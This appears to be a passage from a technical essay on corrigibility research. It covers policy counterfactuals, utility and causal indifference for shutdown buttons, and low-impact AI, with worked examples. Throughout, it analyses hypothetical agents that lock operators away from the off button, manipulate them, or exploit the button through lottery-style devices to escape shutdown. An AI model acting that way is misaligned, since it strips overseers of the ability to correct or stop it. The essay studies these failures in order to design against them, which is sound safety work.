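Even after choosing a default policy, the designer may not know what it would have led to. Suppose the default for the earlier child, who can ask only one question, is to ask the mother. The child actually asks the father, who says "banker". If the parents always agree, the mother would have said "banker" too, and the goal is settled. If their answers are independent, the father's answer is no evidence of what she would have said, and the goal is still an even mixture.

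Yet a child with one question could never tell these two families apart, because in both, either parent says banker half the time. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, analyses an abstract example with this structure. Two environments are *equivalent* if no agent can distinguish them by acting and observing. They are *counterfactually equivalent* only if several agents could not distinguish them even by sharing the same environment, with every chance event turning out the same way for all of them. If two siblings each asked a different parent and compared answers, in enough families, they would discover whether parents tend to agree.

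The difficulty also arises outside made-up families. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) concerns the related task of estimating how each recorded episode would have gone under a different policy. When chance affects what happens next, several causal models can agree about the effects of every intervention and still disagree about how a particular episode would have gone. More data of the same kind doesn't settle which model is right, so the modeller has to add an assumption. A designer who defines a goal by a default policy needs a similar assumption whenever the agent can't learn from its own experience how the actual course of events is linked to the one under the default policy.

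### A robot at the door and at the bar

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the same idea to a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance, the robot may give each attendee an "18 and over" wristband, withhold one, or check their ID. Later, at the bar, it decides whether to serve the same person a drink.

Half the attendees are adults, and each has a two-in-three chance of looking the right age. If the robot doesn't check someone's ID, there is a 1% chance that a human will. If the human finds that the robot made a mistake, they correct the wristband and the robot receives a penalty. The total reward is

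$$R=-I_p-I_i+I_d(2I_w-1).$$

Each $I$ is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The events are a penalty ($p$), an ID check by the robot ($i$), a drink being served ($d$) and the attendee having a wristband ($w$). So a penalty and an ID check each subtract 1, while serving a drink adds 1 if the attendee has a wristband and subtracts 1 otherwise.

Each part of the objective works well alone. A robot whose objective covers only penalties and ID checks gives wristbands to people who look old enough. A robot whose objective covers only drinks serves people who have wristbands. A robot with both parts gives everyone a wristband, because each extra wristband adds a customer.

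If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it risks a penalty with probability 1/300 and can serve half the attendees, for an expected reward of

$$-\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac12=\tfrac{149}{300}.$$

If it gives them to everyone, a human catches it with a minor in one case out of 200. It then pays the penalty and sells no drink. In every other case it earns 1, so its expected reward is

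$$\tfrac{1}{200}(-1)+\tfrac{199}{200}(1)=\tfrac{99}{100}.$$

More spot checks would not easily solve this. If humans check a fraction $c$ of attendees, the same arithmetic gives $1-c$ for the generous policy and $\tfrac12-\tfrac{c}{3}$ for the careful one. Humans would have to check three attendees in four before the generous policy lost its advantage.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a *policy counterfactual*. They replace "has a wristband" in the drinks reward with an event $Y$: the attendee *would have had* a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy $\pi_0$. The probability of $Y$ after a history $h$ is

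$$I_Y(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(w\mid s,\pi_0),$$

where $s$ is the starting state, here whether the attendee is an adult. The robot first uses the evidence to judge the person's age, and then works out how likely a wristband would have been for someone of that age under $\pi_0$.

Their default is "always check ID". Under that policy every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so the probability of $Y$ is the probability that the attendee is an adult. Giving someone a wristband doesn't make them older, so the robot no longer gains customers by doing it. It gives wristbands to people who look old enough and serves the people it believes to be adults.

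The robot uses its default policy only to define its objective. It never checks anyone's ID, and always checking would be a bad way to earn the original reward, with an expected total of −1. The remedy doesn't improve the robot's judgement either. Appearances mislead a third of the time, so about a third of the people it serves are still minors. These are mistakes in telling who is a minor, though, whereas the robot that gave everyone a wristband gained from each minor it let through.

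### Never give a wristband, or always give one

Armstrong and O'Rourke work through only the default that checks ID. The following results for two other defaults come from applying their formula and transition probabilities.

Suppose the default is "never give a wristband", which is the closest the robot can come to doing nothing at the entrance. A minor would never have one, and an adult would have one only if a human happened to check, which has a probability of 1%. So the probability of $Y$ is never above 0.01, and serving a drink always has an expected loss of at least 0.98. The robot still gives wristbands to people who look old enough, because that is the best way to avoid penalties, but it serves nobody at the bar.

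If the default is "always give a wristband", every adult would have one and so would 99% of minors. The probability of $Y$ is never below 0.99, so every drink has an expected reward of at least 0.98 and the robot serves everybody, including minors it gave no wristband at the entrance. It even serves a minor whose wristband a human has just taken away, because in the model such a minor had a 99% chance of keeping it.

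That last result depends on how the designer models chance. Suppose the venue draws lots before the evening begins, so each attendee arrives already marked for a human check or not. The robot can't observe any difference between this model and the original, and Armstrong and O'Rourke use a model of this kind in one of their proofs. But a minor marked for a check would have lost the wristband under the default policy too, so the robot now refuses to serve that minor.

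With "never give" as the default, drawing the lots in advance also affects the entrance. An adult whom a human has marked for a check would have had a wristband, so the robot is rewarded for serving them. It can identify such adults only by withholding their wristbands and seeing whether a human steps in. The penalty for the mistake and the reward for the drink then cancel out, which is slightly better than risking a penalty by giving wristbands to people who look old enough. So the robot withholds wristbands from everyone, treating adults badly to find out who counts as having $Y$, even though it can't change who does.

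"Always check ID" gives the same answer in both models, because the wristband then depends only on age. It was a good choice, but it didn't come from the formula. Armstrong and O'Rourke knew that the robot ought to serve adults, and they chose a policy under which a wristband would show who the adults were. That policy is also quite unlike inaction. If anything, it resembles the never-built baseline, in which the venue would presumably have hired a doorkeeper to check ID.

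### Who controls the actual robot

A policy counterfactual protects the goal from the robot's influence by making the goal independent of everything that happens after the robot starts, including people's decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limit, writing that the method is unsuitable if humans are supposed to use the event to control the agent in the actual world.

Suppose a steward cuts the wristband off a drunk adult. Under the original reward, the robot would stop serving that customer. Under the policy counterfactual, it keeps serving them, because an ID check at the entrance would have given them a wristband. Removing the wristband affects the robot's behavior only if it is evidence about the customer's age. Everitt and colleagues identify the same drawback in their version, where the agent may ignore an actual correction to its reward function if the user would not have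 made that correction under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

They suggest leaving people a way to change the learning process itself, so that they can switch the agent to whatever reward function is currently in place. The agent would plan as though nobody would ever make such a change, so it would have no reason to prevent one. This restores some control, but only by adding a second mechanism that doesn't refer to the default policy.

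In return, the designer gets real protection, which holds even if the robot is capable of finding a way to tamper. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this kind of indifference would persist in an agent far more capable than the people controlling it. With a rule against handing out false wristbands, by contrast, someone would have to anticipate each way of breaking it.

However, making the reward uninfluenceable gives only limited protection. The agent still has a reason to learn its goal quickly, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user to do so. The reward may also still favour the wrong behaviour. Hahm and colleagues tried reward models from outside their experiment that had no preference for the word "AI". Picking the highest-scoring of several answers still made the word more common, because the chat model's better answers were the ones that contained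 it.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the designer wants the robot to follow. An attendee's age is fixed before the robot meets them, and the steward can't change it, so the robot loses little by reading it from an imagined ID check. But the steward judges who has had enough to drink during the evening, in response to what people actually do, and no default policy chosen in advance can replace that judgement. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a different method, based on rare events that the agent can't cause, so that what the robot does at the bar depends on the actual wristband.

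## A shutdown button: conditioning on the press or intervening on it

A shutdown button exists so that people can control the actual agent. The agent therefore has to obey real presses while doing nothing to make them more or less likely. Several designs try to achieve this by having the agent compare its plans while supposing that the button is pressed, or that it isn't. The supposition can be evidential or causal, and the two lead to very different behaviour.

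In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for simple programs, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* that it becomes difficult when the agent can disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

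*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and argues that such agents would ignore the probability of an early shutdown. The older approach lets the agent compare running with being shut down, and tries to make the two exactly equal in value.

### Paying the agent for a press

Suppose Ruth has set her agent to catalogue the archive and keeps a shutdown button on her desk. Two utility functions describe what the agent should do. Like reward functions, they assign a number to each course of events. The ordinary one, $u$, gives 10 for a full day's cataloguing. The shutdown one, $v$, gives 0 for a clean shutdown and less for a messy one. In the simplest design, $u$ applies if nobody presses the button and $v$ applies if somebody does.

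If Ruth has a 20% chance of pressing, the agent expects $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 0=8$ from leaving the button alone. If it can lock her out by giving up one unit of work, it expects 9, so it locks the door. Adding 20 to $v$ reverses the problem, because a press is then worth more than a day's work and the agent has a reason to frighten Ruth into pressing. Adding exactly 10 removes both motives, but only while the day's work is worth 10. If a second archive arrives and the day becomes worth 50, the agent will lock the door.

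So the reward for a press has to adjust automatically. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced a way to do this, using the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it valued the explosion exactly as much as carrying on.

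Armstrong's method produces this equality without requiring anyone to understand the AI's utility function or define "defection". The designer names a random event that will set off the explosives. For each history leading up to that event, the method shifts the utilities of the worlds where the event happens until their average matches that of the worlds where it doesn't. This method is called *utility indifference*, and it is one of several *indifference methods*, which are changes to an agent's reward meant to remove any gain from making an event more or less likely.

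Soares and colleagues studied a version that applies the payment to the press itself. If $a$ is the agent's action before Ruth decides, the combined utility is

$$U=\begin{cases}u & \text{if there is no press,}\\[2pt] v-E[v\mid\text{press};a]+E[u\mid\text{no press};a] & \text{if there is a press.}\end{cases}$$

The subtracted term takes away whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down, and the added term pays it what it would expect to get if it kept running. To find the value of an action, take the expectation of $U$ in the case of a press:

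$$E[U\mid\text{press};a]=E[v\mid\text{press};a]-E[v\mid\text{press};a]+E[u\mid\text{no press};a]=E[u\mid\text{no press};a].$$

Without a press, $U$ is simply $u$, so the expectation is again $E[u\mid\text{no press};a]$. If the probability of a press is $p$, then

$$E[U;a]=(1-p)\,E[u\mid\text{no press};a]+p\,E[u\mid\text{no press};a]=E[u\mid\text{no press};a].$$

The weights $p$ and $1-p$ no longer appear. Locking Ruth out is now worth 9 and leaving the door open is worth 10, so the agent leaves it open. The agent still obeys the button, because after a press the two added terms are constants and it can increase the total only by raising $v$.

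But the press still appears in the formula's condition. The agent chooses the first action that makes $u$ highest, considering only the cases in which nobody presses the button, as though it had learned that no press was coming.

Some simple learning algorithms ignore interruptions without any such compensation. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, summarises a result by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau about Q-learning, the method that trained the robot with two parents. Q-learning values a situation by the best situation the agent can reach next. That next situation is still reachable if somebody interrupts the agent, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid places where it is interrupted. However, this result concerns agents that can't reflect on or modify their own code.

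### A lottery ticket and a button

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, found that an agent of this kind could misuse its button using a lottery. Suppose Ruth's agent spends the day buying a one-in-a-million ticket and building a device that will press the button unless the ticket wins. The prize would pay for a team of archivists, which $u$ values at 1,000. If the ticket loses, nobody catalogues anything and $u$ is 0. The plan's true expected value under $u$ is 0.001, compared with 10 for a day's work.

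With the device in place, though, the button stays up only if the ticket wins:

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{no press};\text{device})=\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+0}=1.$$

The agent therefore values the plan at 1,000 and stops cataloguing. It loses in 999,999 cases out of a million, and then the device presses the button and the agent shuts down with the archive untouched. The agent still values this outcome at 1,000, because the reward for a press equals what it would expect if there were no press.

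Researchers call this an "infinite improbability drive", after a spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. The agent ranks its plans as if it believed it could make a ticket win by promising to press a button if the ticket lost. The ticket's chances don't change, and the agent has no false belief about them.

The same behaviour can arise with less lopsided stakes. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent values heads at 10 and tails at 0, and builds a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. This raises the apparent value of the coin toss from 5 to 10. They connect the behaviour to David Lewis's complaint that *evidential decision theory*, which chooses acts by conditioning on them, recommends "managing the news".

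An agent that can't reach its button can instead commit to doing something destructive whenever events go badly for it, so that the operators will press the button in exactly those cases. If it expects its programmers to switch it off after very good luck, it also has a reason to change the programmers.

It is tempting to blame the payment, which rewards the losing agent as if it had won. But Arbital describes a design without any payment that fails in the same way. It gives the two cases fixed weights, for example

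$$0.75\,E[u\mid\text{no press};a]+0.25\,E[v\mid\text{press};a],$$

so the agent can't gain by making the first case more common than the second. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent undertakes to press the button if and only if it hits. In every case without a press, the Earth is now safe, so the first term goes up. The weights are fixed and the agent still exploits the button, because conditioning lets it choose *which* cases fall under each heading.

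Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered choosing the weights to match the true probability of a press under the chosen action. According to Arbital, there may be no action for which this works. If a press looks unlikely, the agent prefers to tie the button to the asteroid, which makes a press 99% likely. With that weight, the agent prefers a different plan, which makes a press unlikely again. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal therefore set the button by intervention instead of conditioning on the press.

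### Holding the button up by hand

Once the device is in place, the button works like the barometer. A raised button is excellent evidence that the ticket has won, but holding it up by hand does nothing to the ticket. So

$$E[u\mid do(\text{no press});\text{device}]=10^{-6}\times 1000=0.001,$$

and Ruth's agent goes back to the archive.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit Taylor with the resulting design, which they call *causal indifference*. The agent chooses the policy that does best across two suppositions, one in which an intervention holds the button up and one in which an intervention pushes it down. With equal weights, the value of an action is

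$$\tfrac12E[u\mid do(\text{no press});a]+\tfrac12E[v\mid do(\text{press});a].$$

The next table applies the two rules to four ways Ruth's agent could spend its day. In the last, the agent uses helper programs, which make the work slightly more productive but keep running after a shutdown, an outcome that $v$ scores at −1,000.

| Plan | Value by conditioning on no press | Value by intervening both ways |
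|---|---|---|
| Catalogue the archive | 10 | 5 |
| Lock Ruth out, then catalogue | 9 | 4.5 |
| Buy a ticket and build the device | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Catalogue with helpers that ignore the button | 10.1 | −494.95 |

Conditioning ranks the lottery plan first and the unstoppable helpers second, while intervening ranks plain cataloguing first. Only the order of the values in the last column matters. They are smaller mainly because $u$ now counts for only half.

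The helpers illustrate a separate fault in the first method, which Soares and colleagues consider harder to repair than the lottery. Their example is an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't make the machinery respond to the shutdown signal if doing so takes any time at all, however dangerous the result. When the agent makes shutdown worse by 1,000, the subtracted term $E[v\mid\text{press};a]$ also falls by 1,000 and the two changes cancel, so damage that occurs only after a press doesn't lower the agent's expected utility.

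Causal indifference has no such term, so the damage counts. Carey and Everitt show that causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exist, whereas utility indifference requires that the agent still be able to obey after whatever it does first.

*A shutdown problem proposal*, a later online proposal, uses two subagents that can veto each other's choices. One plans as if an intervention held the button up, and the other as if an intervention pushed it down. In the discussion, one contributor explains that this avoids the lottery problem because the agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press. Another suspects that each subagent would try to kill the other before the press to escape its veto.

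### A wire that might fail and a three-sided die

An intervention on a button is imaginary, but a designer can imitate one with a real random event that the agent can't affect. Armstrong's 2010 paper recommends a quantum measurement, because the probability of each result stays constant and the agent can never become certain of the result in advance. If the agent were certain, calculating the average utility of the worlds that couldn't happen would require dividing zero by zero.

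In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), the event is whether a shutdown signal arrives. Pressing the button sends the signal, which almost always gets through but has a tiny chance of being lost. The method sets the value of worlds where the signal arrives equal to the value of worlds where it is lost. The agent then plans as if the signal will never arrive, but still shuts down if it does.

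This stops the lottery plan, because when the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent is rewarded according to what happens when the signal is lost, and in those cases the ticket has still lost. The protection works only if the agent can't tamper with the wire. If the agent could guarantee a press and make the signal fail only if the ticket won, a lost signal would again mean a winning ticket.

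Armstrong admits that this agent has no motive to protect the button either, and may take it apart if it needs the materials. Taylor's version gives it a reason to care about both outcomes by using a three-sided die. With a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, the die comes up "block" and a hidden mechanism stops the button from moving. With the same probability it comes up "force" and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the die has no effect and the button responds to Ruth's finger as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

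$$U=q\,[\text{block}]\,u+(1-q)\,[\text{force}]\,v,$$

where a square bracket is 1 if the die shows that side and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses $q$ between 0 and 1. In expectation this is roughly

$$\varepsilon\big(q\,E[u\mid do(\text{no press})]+(1-q)\,E[v\mid do(\text{press})]\big).$$

The agent leaves the button alone because any effort it spends on the button is wasted. If the die lands on "block", pushing the button achieves nothing and nobody needs to guard it. If the die lands on "force", the button goes down however well the agent guards it. Pushing and guarding work only when the die has no effect, and events in those worlds add nothing to $U$.

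It still obeys Ruth. When it sees that the button is down, the only worlds that count and match what it sees are "force" worlds, where it should maximise $v$. It can't tell these from the far more common worlds in which Ruth pressed the button herself, so it shuts down in both. This also gives it a reason to keep the button readable. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an online post about a similar agent, notes that such an agent would accept a small loss to find out whether the button was down. Taylor expects the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which utility function applies.

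At the concert venue, Armstrong and O'Rourke get a similar effect from the humans' random ID checks, without adding a die. Their robot earns or loses its drinks reward only for attendees whom a human has checked. The robot gains nothing from a false wristband, because a human would have corrected the wristband in every case that affects the reward.

### What the agent does with the unlikely worlds

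Taylor herself found two serious problems with this design, the first of which concerns bets. Ruth's push reliably moves the button when the die has no effect. But the only worlds that matter to the agent are the "block" and "force" worlds, where the button's position doesn't depend on whether she pushed it.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $q$ is one half, and money counts equally under $u$ and $v$. Ruth is about to press the button, and a stranger offers the agent a bet that pays two units if the button sticks and costs one unit if it moves. The agent values the bet at $\tfrac12\times 2-\tfrac12\times 1=0.5$ and accepts. The real chance that the button will stick is one in a million, so the agent loses almost every time.

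Fallenstein had found a similar bet for Armstrong's wire. The agent presses its own button and bets everything it owns that the signal will get lost. Armstrong had altered the agent's values rather than its beliefs, partly because false beliefs in a potentially superintelligent machine could have unpredictable effects. The agent's beliefs are accurate, but anyone who trades with it can profit as if they were false.

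Taylor's second problem, for which she thanks Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If Ruth presses the button and it doesn't move, she will pull the plug, and if that fails she may try something more violent. In "block" worlds, $u$ still applies after a failed press, so her efforts make the agent lose its day's work.

If Ruth presses in 20% of those worlds and then cuts the power, the agent expects to lose $0.2\times 10=2$ units there. It would sacrifice up to a fifth of a day's cataloguing to prevent this, perhaps by persuading her in advance that a stuck button is nothing to worry about. But the real probability of a failed press is one in five million, at which the precaution would be worth only 0.000002 units. Operators could promise not to resist after a failed press, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

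Carey and Everitt give an example in which the operator comes to harm even though the button isn't stuck. The operator would prefer a shutdown half the time and, if left alone, asks for one exactly then. An agent that manipulates the operator earns a little extra ordinary reward, but the operator may then fail to ask. Both kinds of indifference lead the agent to manipulate, and the operator does no better than if the agent had shut down at the start. The agent manipulates the operator for the extra reward, not to avoid the request, and because it is indifferent to the request, it has no reason to protect the operator's judgement.

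Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can produce an agent under human control, but only by assuming that an agent with no stake in the shutdown request will leave the operator able to make it well. This assumption fails whenever the agent has another reason to manipulate the operator. Removing the motive to avoid shutdown still helps, because that motive would otherwise give the agent a reason to manipulate people in nearly every task.

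### Armstrong's modified prior

Taylor says both of her problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all the real probability. Armstrong replied with a method that corrects the agent's beliefs about its goal without changing the probabilities of events. These beliefs are weights on $u$ and $v$, and the agent maximises the weighted mixture.

Before each action, the method works out how far that action would shift the weights on average. Write $\hat P$ for the ordinary weights, $\hat P'$ for the corrected ones and $h_t$ for the history so far. The shift is the *bias* of the action,

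$$B(h_t,a)=\hat P'(\cdot\mid h_t)-E\big[\hat P(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a\big],$$

and after the next observation the agent uses $\hat P'(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})=\hat P(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})+B(h_t,a)$. The corrected weights then stay the same on average, whatever the agent does. They can still move a great deal after a particular observation, so the agent can learn what Ruth intends, which neither of the older methods handled properly.

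In Armstrong's lottery example, the two goals start with equal weight and the agent arranges to receive the first goal if and only if its ticket wins. Without a correction, the first goal's weight would fall to one in a million on average. With the correction, a winning agent pursues the first goal alone, while a losing agent pursues a mixture of 49.99995% of the first and 50.00005% of the second. The first goal's average weight stays at exactly one half. The agent still treats a win as a one-in-a-million event, so it makes sensible bets and has no reason to build the device.

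(Adding $B$ can push a weight below zero. In that case the method chooses the permissible weights that come closest to the ordinary ones while keeping the right average.)

A related post, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, describes the lottery as a flow of probability between the two goals. Losing moves some worlds from $u$ to $v$, and winning moves others from $v$ to $u$. Since losing is more common, the overall flow is towards $v$. A method that reverses only the overall flow has bad effects. "Stratified" indifference is meant to undo each movement separately.

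The modified prior avoids the false odds, but it needs a baseline for how likely a press was before the agent interfered. When a commenter asked how the method would apply to a shutdown button, Armstrong suggested using the probability of a press if the agent followed a particular default policy, $\pi_0$. The method therefore still depends on a default policy, even though actual presses matter too.

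Suppose Ruth would press the button with a probability of 10% under the default policy, and the agent does something so reckless that the probability rises to 60%. The corrected weight on shutdown must still average 10%. It can't fall below zero when she doesn't press, so when she does press it is at most $0.1/0.6$, or about 17%. Even though Ruth pressed the button because of what the agent did, the agent still puts at least five-sixths of the weight on cataloguing, and it will carry on working unless $v$ penalises continued activity heavily.

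Armstrong acknowledges that the agent may end up with a different goal from the one its operators want. His defence is that an agent usually gets more reward when people agree with its goal, so it has some reason to avoid such a gap. He adds that any later manipulation would, on average, only undo the earlier manipulation. Neither point helps Ruth much if she has just seen the agent do something reckless. The button is mainly there for when the agent's behaviour alarms its operators, but the correction discounts presses prompted by that behaviour.

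Armstrong's post was at first mistaken about which of the older methods an agent can influence, and he corrected it after a commenter's questions in the same discussion. The evidential counterfactual is biased (riggable, in the earlier terms) because an action such as building the device changes how often the button is pressed and in which cases. The causal counterfactual is unriggable and uninfluenceable because the quantum event that replaces the press does not depend on anything the agent does.

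### The operators in the agent's plans

An uninfluenceable event protects the goal from tampering, but it cuts the connection between the button and the person who uses it. Anyone who saw Ruth's hand moving towards the button would expect a press. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* points out that an agent which treats the button's position as a constant of nature ignores the hand and reacts only when the button goes down.

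Suppose the agent is moving a fragile crate, and putting it down safely would prevent 5 units of damage if there is a shutdown but lose 6 units of work if there isn't. If the agent weights the two suppositions equally, the precaution is worth $\tfrac12\times 5-\tfrac12\times 6=-0.5$, so it keeps carrying the crate. If it used the real odds, with Ruth 99% likely to press, the precaution would be worth $0.99\times 5-0.01\times 6=4.89$. When Ruth is on holiday and nobody will press, an agent using equal weights still prepares for a shutdown as if it had an even chance of happening.

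Intervening on Ruth's wish to press the button, rather than on the button itself, would preserve the link between the two. But a critic of *Stop button towards a causal solution* objects that the agent might then ignore what she really wants.

The causal agent therefore plans around operators whose intentions may not match the state of their buttons. In "block" worlds, some operators push a button that doesn't move, and the agent has a reason to stop them from trying anything else. In "force" worlds, most operators wanted the agent to keep working and have just watched the button go down by itself. They would presumably try to restart the agent, and if $v$ penalises renewed activity, it has a reason to prevent that too. The real Ruth's button works, and the agent obeys her when she presses it, but until then it plans around these hypothetical operators.

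## An agent that might have failed to switch on

Armstrong also proposed sending an agent's start signal through an unreliable wire. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses such a wire to make "without the agent" an event that could really have happened, in which somebody tried to start the machine and the signal didn't arrive.

In their design the baseline is a standard of comparison, not a source of anybody's wishes. They want a powerful AI to do its job while changing the world as little as possible, so that a badly chosen goal does only limited harm. (An AI told to cure someone's cancer could destroy every cancerous cell by killing the patient.) Its utility is

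$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures how far the world departs from the baseline, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that penalty. They give $u$ an upper limit that the agent can approach without much difficulty, so it can't justify a huge disruption by an even bigger success.

### A wire through unstable gas

The start signal travels along a wire through something that has a tiny chance of blocking it, such as an unstable gas. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given $\neg X$.

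A running agent can work out that $X$ happened. If it then gave $\neg X$ a probability of zero, anything conditional on $\neg X$ would be undefined, so the calculation uses a *prior* distribution that ignores the successful start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with its proposal to ask a predictive AI about a world where the AI's output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes the output immediately. If this supposition contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could look valid.

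Comparing worlds atom by atom would be useless, because atoms end up in different places whatever the agent does. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world $w$ by a list of coarse variables, $V_w$, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions or billions of these, so that an agent couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any list:

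$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's agent can either catalogue the archive on its own machine ($u=9$) or rent thousands of computers and finish sooner ($u=10$). The designer tracks two variables: whether the price of rented computers rises this month, and whether the county uses more electricity than usual.

| Prices and electricity use | Start fails | Agent uses its own machine | Agent rents computers |
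|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rise, high use | 0.15 | 0.155 | 0.72 |
| Prices rise, normal use | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Prices steady, high use | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Prices steady, normal use | 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.02 |

The largest gap from the "start fails" column is 0.005 if the agent uses its own machine and 0.57 if it rents. With $\mu=10$, using its own machine is worth $9-0.05=8.95$ and renting is worth $10-5.7=4.3$, so the agent uses its own machine.

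Armstrong and Levinstein expect extra variables to make the penalty harder to evade, but with this formula they can have the opposite effect. If we add ten yes-or-no variables that behave like independent coin tosses and that the agent doesn't affect, each row of the table splits into 1,024 equal parts, the gap for renting falls to about 0.0006, and the agent rents the computers. Adding up all the gaps instead of taking the largest would avoid this. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) restates the measure in terms of the largest gap on any single variable, which extra variables can't shrink either.

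The wire gives the baseline a definite meaning, whatever formula is used. The designer doesn't have to decide what would count as inaction, because in the baseline the agent isn't running. The agent can't choose the baseline either, because chance determines whether the signal arrives, and does so before the agent does anything. *Acausal trade barriers*, an online post, relies on the same kind of start signal. A reader objected that this only replaced the problem of defining an agent with the problem of defining an event. The reply was that "defining events seems much easier than defining identity".

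Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability "for the sake of simplicity", and say in a footnote that somebody interested in the causal consequences of $X$ might prefer a counterfactual supposition. The choice matters if something other than the gas can stop the machine from starting. Suppose the gas blocks the signal one time in a million, but a power cut stops the machine from starting one time in a hundred thousand. If $\neg X$ means only that the machine didn't start, about 91% of the baseline worlds have a power cut. The agent would then incur a smaller penalty for blacking out the county than for leaving the lights on. Intervening on the signal would leave power cuts at their usual rate, as would defining $\neg X$ narrowly as a blockage in the gas, provided that such blockages happen at random.

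### Ruth presses the switch again

Both readings still include everything that happens after the failure. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in another footnote that people would probably question their probability estimates and try to turn the AI on again.

Ruth would be right to question them. Say the gas blocks one signal in a million, and she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that somebody left a cable loose. When nothing happens, the loose cable is about a thousand times likelier than the gas. She pushes the plug in properly and presses the switch, and the agent starts a minute late. If she does this with probability $r$, the baseline is

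$$P(V\mid\neg X)=r\,P(V\mid\text{late start})+(1-r)\,P(V\mid\text{machine stays off}).$$

If an agent that starts late would act the same as one that starts on time, every gap in the table is multiplied by $1-r$. With $r=0.95$, the gap for renting computers falls from 0.57 to 0.0285. The agent then rents, because renting is worth about 9.7 and staying on its own machine about 9.0. The penalty almost disappears because the baseline now includes nearly all the disruption it was meant to help detect.

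The agent's expectations about its late copy can also be self-fulfilling. The agent does best by working quietly if it expects the copy to work quietly, and by renting computers if it expects the copy to rent them. In the second case, working quietly counts as the high-impact plan because it keeps computer prices lower than they would have been after a failed start. So the agent's baseline still depends on how agents like it behave, even though the agent can't make the signal fail.

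Arbital's *Low impact* describes a similar problem, which it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if one does nothing, the other does all of it. Each finds that its own inaction would make almost no difference, though together they have a very large impact. The noisy wire helps if the agent builds a backup after starting, because that backup doesn't exist in the baseline and building it counts as impact. It doesn't help if the company already owns the backup, since the backup then exists in the baseline too.

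Armstrong and Levinstein make use of this dependence on which machines are missing. In their example, an asteroid is approaching, and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other failed to start. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the working AI does, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count as having a low impact. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each must then explain away the evidence that the other is running.

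Their footnote points to two possible remedies for the restarts. The first, in the online post *humans get different counterfactuals*, adds a decoy barrier that the signal must pass before it reaches the gas. The decoy blocks the signal one time in a hundred, and people can't tell which barrier was responsible. When the machine doesn't start, they conclude with about 99.99% confidence that the decoy blocked the signal, so they don't decide that all their models are wrong. Because such a failure is fairly likely, they can also plan for it in advance.

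That deals with the alarm but not the restart. If anything, people are more likely to press the button again if they know the machine fails once in a hundred attempts. The post relies on people arranging commitments or insurance beforehand so that they don't try again immediately. In the baseline, then, Ruth has promised to leave the machine off for the rest of the month and keeps her promise. That world is coherent, but someone had to design her behaviour in it.

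*Acausal trade barriers* supplies the second remedy, originally designed to stop agents from cooperating without communicating. It replaces a utility $p$ with $p-E(p\mid\neg X)$, so an agent gets credit only for what it adds by being switched on. In the post's example, one agent values paperclips and another values staples, and each might make ten of the other's favourite item, hoping the other will do the same. The paperclip agent would have received its ten paperclips even if it had failed to start, so the subtraction cancels them and removes its reason to cooperate.

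Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting this method so that an agent disregards later attempts to start it, but they don't work out how. If Ruth would simply restart the machine after a failed start, applying the method unchanged would give the agent that started on time almost no credit for cataloguing her archive, because a late copy would have done it anyway.

### Why they put the agent in a box

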